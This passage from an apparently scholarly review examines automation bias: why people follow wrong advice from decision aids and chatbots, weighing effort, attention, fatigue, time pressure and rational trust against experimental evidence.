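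The experiment is small, and each student saw only one wrong diagnosis. The researchers' analysis of variance gave a p-value below 0.02 for the difference between seven and one. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small counts, gives about 0.04, and two more errors in the tired group would have made the difference nonsignificant. The students also knew they were in a study of sleep loss, which may have made them more careful than a doctor at the end of an ordinary night shift.

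The study also did not test low workload. Besides handling faults, the students had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to the radio link about twice a minute, and the counter ran whenever there was a fault. We therefore cannot tell from the seven errors among rested students how often people go wrong with a single task and no time pressure. The researchers thought that the extra care at night might depend on a fairly light overall workload, which leaves a sleepy person with the capacity to do more.

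Clegg, Wickens and colleagues followed up the finding with milder fatigue in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They used the same life-support simulation but let people sleep, and compared sessions at 5 a.m. and 5 p.m. Among the 49 participants, those tested at 5 a.m. again inspected the system more often before the aid's first failure. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, they took more steps to verify it than they had for correct ones, while the 5 p.m. group took no more than before.

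The extra checking did not help them. At the first failure, only 17% of all repair orders were correct, and the time of day made no significant difference. When the aid was missing in a later block, 66% were correct. One likely reason is that these participants had too little training to interpret the extra readings. They had 30 to 40 minutes of instruction and a short practice run, whereas the Berlin students had four hours and then had to pass a test.

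Fatigue did reduce monitoring in a second task that Clegg and colleagues gave the same people, who had to do four jobs at once. They noticed 64% of the red warning lights at 5 a.m., compared with 85% at 5 p.m., and the gap appeared only when another of the jobs, tracking a target, was at its hardest. Participants in earlier work had rated watching for the lights as boring and unimportant. Limited capacity ought to show in a dull job like this, which people drop first when they are stretched. The two experiments do not support the common claim in medical writing that tired people accept a machine's advice more readily, although neither involved clinicians or several bad nights in a row.

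### Reported load in the prescribing experiment

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018) reanalyzed the data on the 120 medical students to see how hard they had found the work. If the limited-capacity version were right, the students who made errors should have been under the most strain. But students who made omission errors, missing the dangerous medicine, reported lower cognitive load (less mental demand) than students who caught it.

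If we treat this as evidence about causes, it suggests that overload did not produce the errors, since overwhelmed people would be unlikely to report an easier time than people who were coping. It agrees with the finding that the complex scenarios felt harder but did not lead to more errors when the aid was wrong.

The same result can also support effort aversion. The students who made omission errors may have felt less load because they did less work. Entering a prescription when no alert appears is easier than looking up each drug. On this reading, the students who erred had spare capacity but withheld the effort.

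The error could also have caused the lower rating, rather than the reverse. A student who noticed a dangerous medicine had to decide whether it was really dangerous and what to do about it, which is demanding work that a student who noticed nothing did not have to do. Students who missed the problem would then report lower load whatever the reason they missed it, even if they had searched thoroughly and been unlucky.

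A rating of load mixes what a task demands with what a person puts in, and the students' ratings included the work of checking itself. The Berlin experiment, which used an experimental manipulation, shows the same pattern. Its students reported more effort and made fewer errors at night. Neither result supports the idea that people make these errors when they are working hardest. The load ratings are compatible with both withheld effort and an unlucky search, so a researcher would have to record what each student looked at to tell the two apart.

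### Deadlines

Results on time pressure are mixed. In a simulated search for targets from a drone, hurried participants relied more on an automated aid than participants who had time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was poor. In other work with such aids, people with plenty of time often overruled a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Time pressure raised their performance to the aid's level.

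Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied the effect with puzzles about sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine from a list of symptoms and a set of rules, with all the information on the screen. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, and gave a short reason each time. Some participants saw its advice along with the puzzle, some only after giving an answer of their own, and some got a random mixture that included puzzles without advice.

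Under time pressure, one timer counted down the whole shift and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. If a participant overran the 60 seconds, the number turned red, but nothing else happened. Overreliance was the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant matched. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without timers throughout.

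| When the advice appeared | First experiment: no timers | First experiment: timers | Second experiment: no timers | Second experiment: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 41% | 59% |
| After the person's own answer | 37% | 42% | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 59% | 65% | 50% | 44% |

The first experiment found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure when the advice came with the puzzle. People who had worked under time pressure kept their faster habits after it was removed, which made the conditions harder to compare. The second experiment avoided this problem by keeping the groups separate, and overreliance rose from 41% to 59% with time pressure. This is good evidence that time pressure can make people follow bad advice more often.

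It is harder to say how much of the rise is *X*. Without any AI, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under time pressure, and some of the worse choices people made when hurried would have matched the AI's by accident. To settle this, we would need to know how often people without advice picked the medicine the AI would have recommended, which Swaroop and colleagues do not report.

The 41% without timers is not a clean measure of behavior without pressure either, because those participants had also been asked to treat as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes, and the best performer in each condition won a bonus. Half of the flawed recommendations were for medicines that worked but were not the best, so a person who checked one of these would have found that the medicine worked. Some of the 41% therefore reflects people who checked the advice, found it good enough and moved on.

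Reliance also rose for a reason other than time pressure. Without timers, people in the mixed condition followed flawed advice that came with the puzzle more often than people whose advice always came with the puzzle. Getting it that way only some of the time seems to have made them value it more. The puzzles took the same amount of work, so reliance can change without a change in load.

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 pathology experts in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. The experts estimated what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

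The researchers counted automation bias only when an expert first placed an image on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, then moved to the wrong side when shown a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 judgements in each condition, with and without the countdown. The design and figures match those of *Stuck on Suggestions* so closely that the two papers probably describe the same experiment and should not count as two null results.

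The countdown may have had an effect even though the counts were equal. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate with the countdown, so they may have had fewer correct judgements for the AI to overturn, and the same 19 cases would then be a larger share of those judgements. The experts also moved closer to the AI's estimates with the countdown. On a scale from 0 (keeping one's earlier estimate) to 1 (adopting the AI's), the average over all images rose from 0.49 to 0.55.

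*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) appears to analyse the same sessions. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier mistake. Under time pressure this link was weaker, although the experts relied on the AI more overall. Hurried experts seem to have relied on the AI's estimate whether or not it agreed with what they would have said themselves.

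Some of the disagreement between these studies may come from whether people saw the AI's advice before or after answering. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first, and giving them less time to revise their answer usually made them rely on the AI less. This makes sense if haste pushes people towards whatever takes the least work, since the easiest thing is to accept advice that comes first but to keep an answer they have already given.

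Rieger and Manzey's experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* also suggest that it matters whether advice comes before or after a person's own assessment. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage and had either 4.5 or 9 seconds for each. Time pressure made their decisions worse, and an aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after their own assessment. Even then, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. Nine seconds is still a short time to search an image, so these experiments compare two levels of time pressure and cannot show what people do when they are free to take their time.

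### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Later experiments with a chatbot include both an untimed condition and a comparison with people who had no aid. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning puzzles, each designed so that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Participants with access to the chatbot could consult it as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, each with a brief explanation. The model was GPT-4o, but this choice probably matters little because the instructions fixed its answers to the puzzles.

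In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a university laboratory with no deadline. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People who consulted it and got a wrong answer followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong answers were the ones that people tend to reach unaided. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure, but it includes the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If the faulty chatbot did harm only on puzzles where people opened it, the 14-point overall drop corresponds to about 27 points on those puzzles. That is a substantial value of *A* for a task with no competing work and no time pressure. The task is also very different from prescribing, so the medical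 students' errors are less likely to have been due to some peculiarity of the alerts.

In the second experiment, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle and the rest had unlimited time. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 74.6% of the time without the limit and 72.3% with it. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance. Nor did people consult the chatbot more often under time pressure, opening it on 53.9% of puzzles without the limit and 49.9% with it.

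The time limit was certainly strict enough to affect performance, since accuracy on the one puzzle that each participant attempted without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6% under the limit. If anything, it was too strict for this purpose. Participants had only thirty seconds to read the puzzle, type a question and read the reply, and the researchers counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer. People also followed correct answers less often when hurried (67.4% against 80.3%), which suggests that some ran out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer. Running out of time could also have hidden an increase in how readily people accepted wrong answers.

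These experiments come closest to supplying all four error rates. In a pooled analysis of the paper's three experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on puzzles without the chatbot and by 11.3 points on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong. The faulty chatbot therefore did about two points less harm under time pressure, so *X* is effectively zero. This doesn't prove that time pressure has no effect on reliance, because accuracy with the faulty chatbot was already low and had less room to fall. But the results from the aided puzzles alone would have been misleading, because an 11-point drop looks like a large effect of time pressure on reliance.

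Capacity can also mean a person's lasting ability, rather than what is left over from other work. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute test of reasoning ability were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second, the same test did not predict whether people followed the chatbot's advice. The evidence that low ability contributes to these errors is therefore inconsistent, and giving people more time would not remove a lack of ability.

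A third experiment offered some participants a 20-cent bonus and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. They overruled the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Effort aversion predicts this increase, because a higher stake makes checking more worthwhile. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot makes mistakes, and Shaw and Nave introduced it together with the money, so the increase could come from greater effort, lower trust or both. Either way, without the money and feedback, people had questioned the chatbot much less than they were able to, even though they had no time limit.

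### Which version these results damage

The findings refute the strict limited-capacity version, which predicts that *A* will be near zero when people have one task and no deadline. *A* was large both among medical students with alerts and among people solving puzzles with a chatbot. This version is still a fair description of some monitoring tasks, such as those in the flight simulations of the 1990s.

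The milder version, on which pressure adds to errors that would occur anyway, is better supported. The alien puzzles and the drone search support it for time pressure when advice comes first, although neither result isolates *X*. The chatbot experiment showed no sign of this effect, and sleep loss had the opposite effect. Pressure probably increases these errors in some settings, by an amount that depends on whether people can respond by trying harder and on which answer is easiest to give.

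None of this refutes effort accounts as a whole, because what raises errors above a baseline may not be what produces the baseline. Rain makes a commute longer, and a long commute on a dry day doesn't show that rain has no effect on traffic. Similarly, a large baseline (*A*) shows that something other than pressure causes errors, but it does not show whether pressure adds more (*X*). An experiment that finds no *X* also does not show what causes *A*.

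Effort aversion could explain automation bias under low workload. It is also compatible with finding no increase in bias as workload rises, because if checking already seems to take more effort than it is worth, people will skip it even when workload is low. The sleep-loss result is the main problem for this account, since tired people should have found checking more effortful, yet they checked more.

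The difference matters for anyone trying to reduce the errors. More staff, longer appointments and better rest act on *X*, and on this evidence many doctors in a hospital that provided all of them would still accept a false alert. Reducing *A* requires knowing why people with time and energy to spare go wrong. Skipped checks may be only part of the answer, because the rested students in Berlin who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened more than half of the readings they needed.

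## The argument that attention fails even when people check

If people who check an aid still follow its mistakes, skipped checks cannot fully explain automation bias. Some researchers argue that attention can also fail, so that people check an aid without taking in what they see, which is called looking without seeing.

To catch an aid's mistake, a person has to open the information that contradicts it, take that information in, and act on it instead of on the advice. Let *o* be the chance of opening the information, *s* the chance of taking it in once it is open, and *w* the chance of acting on it once it has registered. Ignoring lucky guesses, the chance of catching the mistake is then

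*o* × *s* × *w*

Effort accounts, as researchers usually state them, concern whether people open the information they need to check the aid. The attention argument concerns whether they take in what they have opened, which an experimenter who records only what people open will miss. Someone who notices that the information conflicts with the aid and sides with the aid anyway makes a different error, in weighing the two.

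### How a reliable aid could dull attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly treated as separate problems. In their model, people who work with an aid that is usually right gradually pay less attention to it and to the raw information behind it. How much their attention drops depends on the person, the situation and the aid. They then take in less of the information that could show the aid to be wrong. This does no harm while the aid is right, but when it fails, they miss a problem or follow bad advice.

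The tendency can reinforce itself. An office worker who skims a spell-checked letter and hears no complaint has a little more reason to skim the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because their carelessness keeps having no bad consequences. But when the aid fails, people trust it less and check more.

This resembles effort aversion. In the earlier inequality, a run of good advice lowers *p*, the perceived chance that the aid is wrong, which makes checking less worthwhile. The attention model differs in that attention can drift without people choosing or noticing it. In practice the two explanations overlap, because a person who pays less attention also saves effort, and that saving may strengthen the habit.

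It is uncertain whether the model applies when workload is low. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They do not state the same condition for automation bias with decision aids, though they think this bias depends on similar processes. If automation bias also requires competing tasks, the model is a form of the limited-capacity version, and the medical students' errors count against it. If not, the model needs another explanation for why attention would weaken in a person who has nothing else to do.

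### Opening every reading and still going wrong

The main evidence for looking without seeing comes from two experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which has the same main title as the luggage-screening paper by Rieger and Manzey. Both experiments used the life-support simulation from the sleep-loss experiment, in which students diagnose faults by opening readings of tanks, valves and past values.

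In the first experiment, 56 engineering students spent four and a half hours learning the system and passed a test on it. On a second day, they worked through five 40-minute blocks. Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves, while the other 42 had an aid in the three middle blocks. Some students' aid only gave a diagnosis, some also had the repair steps listed, and the rest had an aid that carried out those steps once they confirmed them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

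Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so a trained person could evidently identify it from the readings. By the measure used earlier, the faulty aid added about 36 percentage points to the error rate.

The simulation recorded which readings each student opened. Of the 18 students who missed the mistake, seven had left the check incomplete, but the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. A complete check was therefore a poor safeguard. At least 31% of complete checks failed, which is 11 of 35 if all 24 students who caught the mistake had also checked completely, and a higher share if some had not.

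Manzey and colleagues also measured how long students spent on each reading. While the aid was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis took about as long as those who later caught it. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the mistake slowed down, presumably because something did not fit, while those who followed the aid kept to their usual pace. The researchers concluded that the students who followed the aid had failed to notice the conflict, rather than noticing it and dismissing it.

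The timing supports this less firmly than it seems. The comparison covers all the students who erred, including the seven with incomplete checks. Some of those seven may never have opened a reading that contradicted the aid, so they would have had no reason to slow down. The timing therefore does not show how the 11 complete checkers behaved. Moreover, people slow down after they notice a conflict, so the absence of slowing suggests that the students did not notice one but does not explain why.

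The records show mouse clicks, not eye movements, so a student could have opened a reading and looked at something else. Manzey and colleagues therefore also point to a study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), who tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator. The pilots looked at the indicator showing what their flight management system was doing and still made mistakes about it. Psychologists have seen this kind of failure in other settings and call it inattentional blindness, in which people miss something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

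A simpler possibility is that some of the 11 saw the readings but misunderstood them. In the first block, before they had the aid, the same students got roughly one diagnosis in six wrong. The researchers consider misunderstanding unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. Their view is supported by the fact that 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed that fault correctly, although a group of 14 is too small to rule out misunderstanding by a few individuals.

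### What people remembered seeing

The second experiment directly tested what people had taken in. Manzey and colleagues gave 88 new students the aid that carried out repairs by itself. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and the student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had looked at, and how the critical readings related to one another.

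| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| of these, had not opened every necessary reading | 7 | 6 |
| of these, had opened every one but misremembered them | Not tested | 4 |
| of these, had opened every one and remembered them correctly | Not tested | 1 |

Three of the four students with faulty recall said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis had been right. In fact, it had been much lower. The fourth could not correctly recall how two of the readings were related. The one student who remembered the contradiction accurately gave no clear reason for following the aid. This is the only clear case in which someone saw the evidence and overruled it.

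Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. That is strikingly different from four out of five, but the comparison is not quite fair, because students who noticed that the nitrogen flow was too low had a reason to remember a reading that had just changed their decision. A better comparison would be with students who had accepted a correct diagnosis. If they also remembered the readings badly, then students would usually check a trusted aid superficially, and the wrong diagnosis would have revealed this habit rather than caused it.

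The false reports about nitrogen could also have arisen after the students looked at the reading. A student who has accepted a diagnosis may infer the flow from it instead of remembering the reading. Stopping the simulation immediately left little time for forgetting, but this inference takes only a moment.

When the airline pilots studied by Mosier, Skitka and Heers described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who had shut down an engine after a false fire message might, for example, recall another sign of fire that never appeared. But these pilots were explaining their decisions afterwards, and people easily fill in details when they justify something they have done. The false memories therefore show that people's recollections can come to agree with the aid, but not that the pilots' perception did at the time.

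The nitrogen reports are better evidence because the researchers knew which readings the students had opened and asked about them immediately. Still, the recall evidence for looking without seeing comes from only four people. In the first experiment, 11 students had opened everything, which suggests that looking without seeing may be more common, but nobody asked them what they had seen.

The false reports may also mean that expectation matters more than a shortage of attention. People may see what the aid has led them to expect, much as writers read a missing word into their own sentences. Manzey and colleagues doubted that a bias towards confirming the diagnosis could explain the errors in their first experiment, because the contradiction was so clear. That explanation is harder to dismiss after the second experiment, in which three students reported exactly the value that the aid's diagnosis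 implied.

### Whether attention fades with experience

If learned carelessness explains these errors, people should make more of them after a longer run of correct advice. The second experiment also tested this. Half the students received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the other half received 20. In each half, 22 of the 44 students had also seen the aid fail once at the beginning, so there were four groups of 22.

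| Earlier experience of a wrong diagnosis | Errors after 5 correct diagnoses | Errors after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The longer run of good advice did not lead to more errors. Overall, six students erred after five correct diagnoses, and five erred after 20. Students who had never seen the aid fail came to trust it more over the first three blocks, but they still checked an average of 92% of the necessary readings, with no significant decline.

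In the first experiment, students opened fewer of the useful but inessential readings as the session went on, but they continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. In the sleep-loss experiment, however, the rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had been checking less and less for hours, so the evidence on this step of the model is mixed.

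These tests may have come too late to detect the decline. The aid was always right during practice, so even the students with the shorter run had seen it succeed several times before the experiment began. A session of a few hours may also be too short, since Manzey and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory develop such habits over months and years.

One failure had a much clearer effect than a series of successes. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed its final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Those who had seen a failure also checked 97.4% of the necessary readings. They needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust, and even then they checked nearly as much.

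Everyone in the experiment had been told that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect beyond that of the warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That seems right for instructions alone, but too pessimistic about training in which people see the aid fail.

### When there is too little to do

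Several researchers have suggested that low workload can itself weaken attention. If so, people with one task and plenty of time may not be at their most attentive. Young and Stanton argue in *Attention and automation* that having too little to do can harm performance at least as much as having too much. They explain this with malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that attentional capacity shrinks when mental workload falls.

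This changes the limited-capacity inequality, *v* ≤ *K* − *D*, where *v* is the capacity a check needs, *K* is the person's total capacity, and *D* is the capacity other demands take up. Suppose a person has a capacity of 100, other tasks take up 40, and a check needs 55. The check fits into the remaining 60. Without the other tasks, it fits easily if capacity stays at 100 and still fits if capacity shrinks to 80. But if capacity shrinks to 50, the check no longer fits, even though the person has nothing else to do. Lower workload therefore leaves less room for checking only when capacity falls by more than the workload does.

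The experiments on automation bias offer little support for such a large fall. In the flight simulations of the 1990s, people who only had to monitor a display caught nearly all the automation's failures. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students reported the largest drop in workload with the aid that carried out the repairs. If underload caused the errors, students with that aid should have made the most. Five of the 14 followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with six and seven in the groups whose aids did less. The groups were small, and none of the students was really idle, but these results do not suggest that underload caused the errors.

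The medical students' ratings fit the theory better, because those who missed the dangerous medicine reported lower mental demand. Other explanations also fit these ratings, however. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure attentional capacity separately from the errors, for instance by testing how well people handle a sudden extra task after a quiet period.

Research on vigilance offers almost the opposite explanation. Vigilance means watching for rare signals over a long period, as a baggage inspector or radar operator does, and people usually detect fewer signals as time goes on. According to Grier (2003), researchers traditionally saw the work as dull but undemanding and attributed the decline to low arousal from having too little to do.

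The newer view is that watching for rare signals takes hard mental work, even when it looks easy. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reached this conclusion in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* after reviewing evidence from task performance, measures of brain activity, and people's ratings of workload and stress. Watching also leaves people less engaged and more distressed, especially when the signals are hard to detect.

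Researchers have not settled the dispute. Helton and Russell (2015) contrast theories that attribute failing attention to monotony with resource theories, in which sustained watching drains the capacity it depends on. Resource theorists mean specific mental resources for controlling attention, not a general supply of willpower. The disagreement matters in practice because a bored person may need more to do, while someone whose resources are running low needs a break or a shorter watch.

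If the resource theorists are right, people with only one task can still be under load. Checking a good aid resembles a vigilance task because the person looks through many correct answers for a rare wrong one. The limited-capacity version could then still hold in a revised form, in which supervising the aid uses up the capacity. This form would predict that people make more errors the longer they work.

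That prediction fails in the experiments where it should show most clearly. Students in the life-support simulation made no more errors after about two hours with the aid than after half an hour. The medical students' session was probably little longer than half an hour, and they could pause, unlike a radar operator who has to watch continuously. Loss of vigilance is a poor explanation for errors in short, self-paced tasks, though it may help explain the errors of someone who reads mammograms all morning.

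### Lapses and saved effort

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues do not show that looking without seeing occurs under low workload, because the students had side tasks and a running counter, as in the sleep-loss experiment. A student could have checked the nitrogen flow while thinking about the next carbon dioxide level to record.

The extra tasks cannot be the whole explanation, because the unaided students had them too and nearly all diagnosed the fault correctly. But the unaided students had to understand the readings to reach a diagnosis, while the aid had already given the other students one, so they could open the readings, learn nothing from them and still order a repair.

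Looking without seeing could therefore be a way of saving effort. The effort of a check, *c*, includes both the click that opens a reading and the thought needed to work out what it means for the diagnosis. A student who has to check every diagnosis can follow the instruction by opening the readings without thinking about them. Effort aversion would then explain a low *s* as well as a low *o*, and the 11 students who opened everything would no longer be evidence against it.

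There is some evidence that students saved effort in this way. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for faults that two readings could confirm, but 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required intervening in the system and watching the result. The students whose aid carried out the repairs were the most likely to skip these laborious interventions, although they usually opened the readings, which was easier. A student could similarly open a single reading without doing the work of interpreting it.

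The timing is harder to reconcile with deliberate skimming. Before the aid failed, students who would later follow it spent as long on each reading as students who would later catch the mistake. If the first group had been in the habit of merely clicking, they should have been faster. The false memories also suggest that at least some students did not realise how little they had taken in. Someone who knew they had barely glanced at the nitrogen flow might be expected to say so, although a questionnaire can push people into a definite answer.

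Involuntary lapses also have trouble explaining some findings. People lapse more when they are short of sleep, yet the sleepy students in Berlin followed the wrong diagnosis less often than the rested ones. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail caught its final mistake. So when people have reason to expect a contradiction, they can usually overcome whatever stops them from seeing it.

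Accountability should help separate the explanations, because people who have to answer for their decisions have more reason to make an effort. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable their pilots were and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers looked for this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. So it is unclear whether accountability changes how well people take in what they look at, or only how much they look at.

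A better test would raise the reward for catching an error without telling people anything new about the aid's reliability. Researchers would then look only at people who had opened all the necessary readings and ask them immediately what they had seen. If people had been withholding effort, a higher reward should make them take in more of what they opened. If their lapses were involuntary, the reward might persuade more people to open the readings but should do little to improve how much they took in. Researchers could also stop the simulation after some correct diagnoses to learn how well people normally remember the readings.

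Eye tracking would show whether people had looked at the readings, and pupil size, which tends to increase with mental effort, would give some indication of how hard they were working. Neither measure would be decisive alone, since people can stare at a number while thinking about something else, and pupils also react to light and surprise. A reward might also improve attention that people cannot fully control, so only a large improvement would clearly favour the explanation that they had been withholding effort.

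Such a test would need far more people than these experiments had. Suppose that 31% of complete checks fail, as in the lower estimate from the first experiment, and that a reward halves that rate. Researchers would need about 110 people with complete checks in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the difference, whereas the first experiment had at most 35.

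## The argument that people believe the aid rather than spare themselves work

An aid's output is itself evidence, so a person who follows a wrong aid may still have used the evidence properly. Explanations based on effort or attention rest on the assumption that such a person has not. Someone may work out an answer in full and then abandon it because it conflicts with the output of an aid that is usually right. That person has saved no effort and is wrong only because the aid is wrong in this case.

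This explanation mainly concerns *w*, the chance that people who have taken in information that contradicts the aid will act on it. Believing the aid can also make people less likely to look for that information, since they are already confident.

### When following the aid is the best policy

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, each equally likely to be right. An aid gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a person working alone does so 75% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong on the questions that the person gets wrong. Over 1,000 questions, the average result is:

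| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 75 |
| Person wrong | 225 | 25 |

The two disagree on 300 questions, and the aid is right on 225 of them, so when they disagree the odds are 3 to 1 that the aid is right. If the person has no other way of telling which answer is right, the best policy is to take the aid's answer every time. The person then makes 100 errors instead of 250.

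All 100 of those errors fall on the questions that the aid gets wrong, and the person would have answered 75 of those questions correctly alone. An experimenter who examined only those questions would find an error rate of 100% with the aid and 25% without it. That gap is larger than the effect of false alerts on the medical students, even though the person is following the best available policy, which cuts total errors by more than half.

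The odds in a disagreement favour the aid even if its errors and the person's are not independent. If the same questions were hard for both, and both were wrong on 80 of them, the odds would favour the aid even more, by 170 to 20. If they were never wrong together, the odds would still be 250 to 100. With only two possible answers, whichever of the two is more accurate is always right in most disagreements.

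It matters much more whether people can tell which of their own answers are reliable. Suppose the person's 75% is an average of 95% on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. When the person and the aid disagree on an easy question, the person is right about twice as often. The best policy is to overrule the aid on easy questions and follow it on hard ones, which cuts errors from 100 to 75. Someone who follows the aid on every question ignores useful knowledge about their own ability.

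The situation of the 46 physicians who answered clinical questions before seeing a language model's answer was similar to this example. They accepted wrong advice far more often when it came with a supporting citation. This is consistent with weighing evidence, because a citation looks like another reason to believe the answer. But the citation may also have made checking seem unnecessary, so the result does not completely rule out effort-saving.

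The medical students also had reason to believe their alerts. They missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines when working alone, and the researchers had told them the alerts were highly accurate. But the alerts were wrong in three of the six scenarios that had them. A student who trusted the researchers' description would have relied on the alerts more than their accuracy justified, and that mistake would have come as much from the description as from the student.

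### Missed failures and the best rate of checking

What a person believes about an automated machine also affects how often they should check it. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that missing a failure does not by itself show complacency, although researchers have often called people complacent for missing a failure or noticing it late. Someone watching several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, so they can miss a failure even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. Moray and Inagaki would call that person complacent only if they checked the instrument less often than the best rate.

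In the flight experiment with undergraduates, for example, a gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. If the best way to divide attention between the joystick, the map and the gauges were to look at each gauge every 15 seconds, a third of the red readings would appear and disappear between looks. A student who missed only those would be monitoring as well as anyone could.

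How often a person should check a machine depends on how quickly a reading can change, how often the machine fails, how much a missed failure matters, and what the person would otherwise be watching. People who learn that a machine rarely fails should spend more of their time on something else. They will then miss more of its rare failures, but better work elsewhere may justify this.

Moray and Inagaki also warned that supposedly complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", as quoted in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. If a display shows a failure for only ten seconds while the operator has three other jobs, telling the operator to be more vigilant will not prevent missed failures.

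In the flight simulations of the 1990s, even people whose automated routine was consistently poor caught few of its failures. Rational monitoring does not explain this, because someone who had learned that a routine missed many malfunctions should have watched it more closely.

Parasuraman and Manzey replied that some experiments had compared how much people checked with how much they ought to have checked, a normative standard, and had found that they checked less. The life-support simulation provides the clearest standard because researchers can list the readings a student needs to confirm each diagnosis. This meets Moray and Inagaki's demand that researchers measure checking itself instead of inferring it from a missed failure.

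However, the standard ignores the time and effort that checking takes. It includes every reading needed for certainty, however long the reading takes to open and interpret and however rarely the aid is wrong. A student who opens 92% of these readings falls short of the standard, but nobody can say whether the other 8% were worth opening without knowing how much time and effort they would have taken and how likely they were to expose an error. The shortfall shows that students disobeyed an instruction to check every diagnosis, but not that they misjudged how much checking was worthwhile.

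*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a cost to each person's pattern of looking, so that researchers can compare it with a standard, the pattern with the lowest cost. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored at a higher cost than necessary but became more efficient over time.

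The paper concludes that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency, since people who were growing careless should have moved further from the best pattern. This fits the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which participants checked increasingly efficiently. But people can become more efficient and still check too little, and those in the model's data did monitor poorly overall.

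The model also implies that the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the automation is. This is surprising, because a machine that rarely fails would seem to need less watching. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person if they made different assumptions about how reliability affects the best rate of looking. The costs in such a model need not match what a person feels. Eye-tracking research on people watching banks of dials suggests that where they look depends partly on effort, how quickly each dial changes, and how conspicuous it is.

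The rational-monitoring defence is much weaker when people have a single task and no deadline. The medical students had no other display to watch, so they missed nothing elsewhere by looking up a drug, and the dangerous medicine did not disappear after ten seconds. If skipping the drug reference was still rational, it must have been because using it took time or mental work that they preferred to save, or because they expected to learn nothing from it. The defence then depends on the time or effort that checking takes, just as effort accounts do.

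### Advice that changes the reasoning

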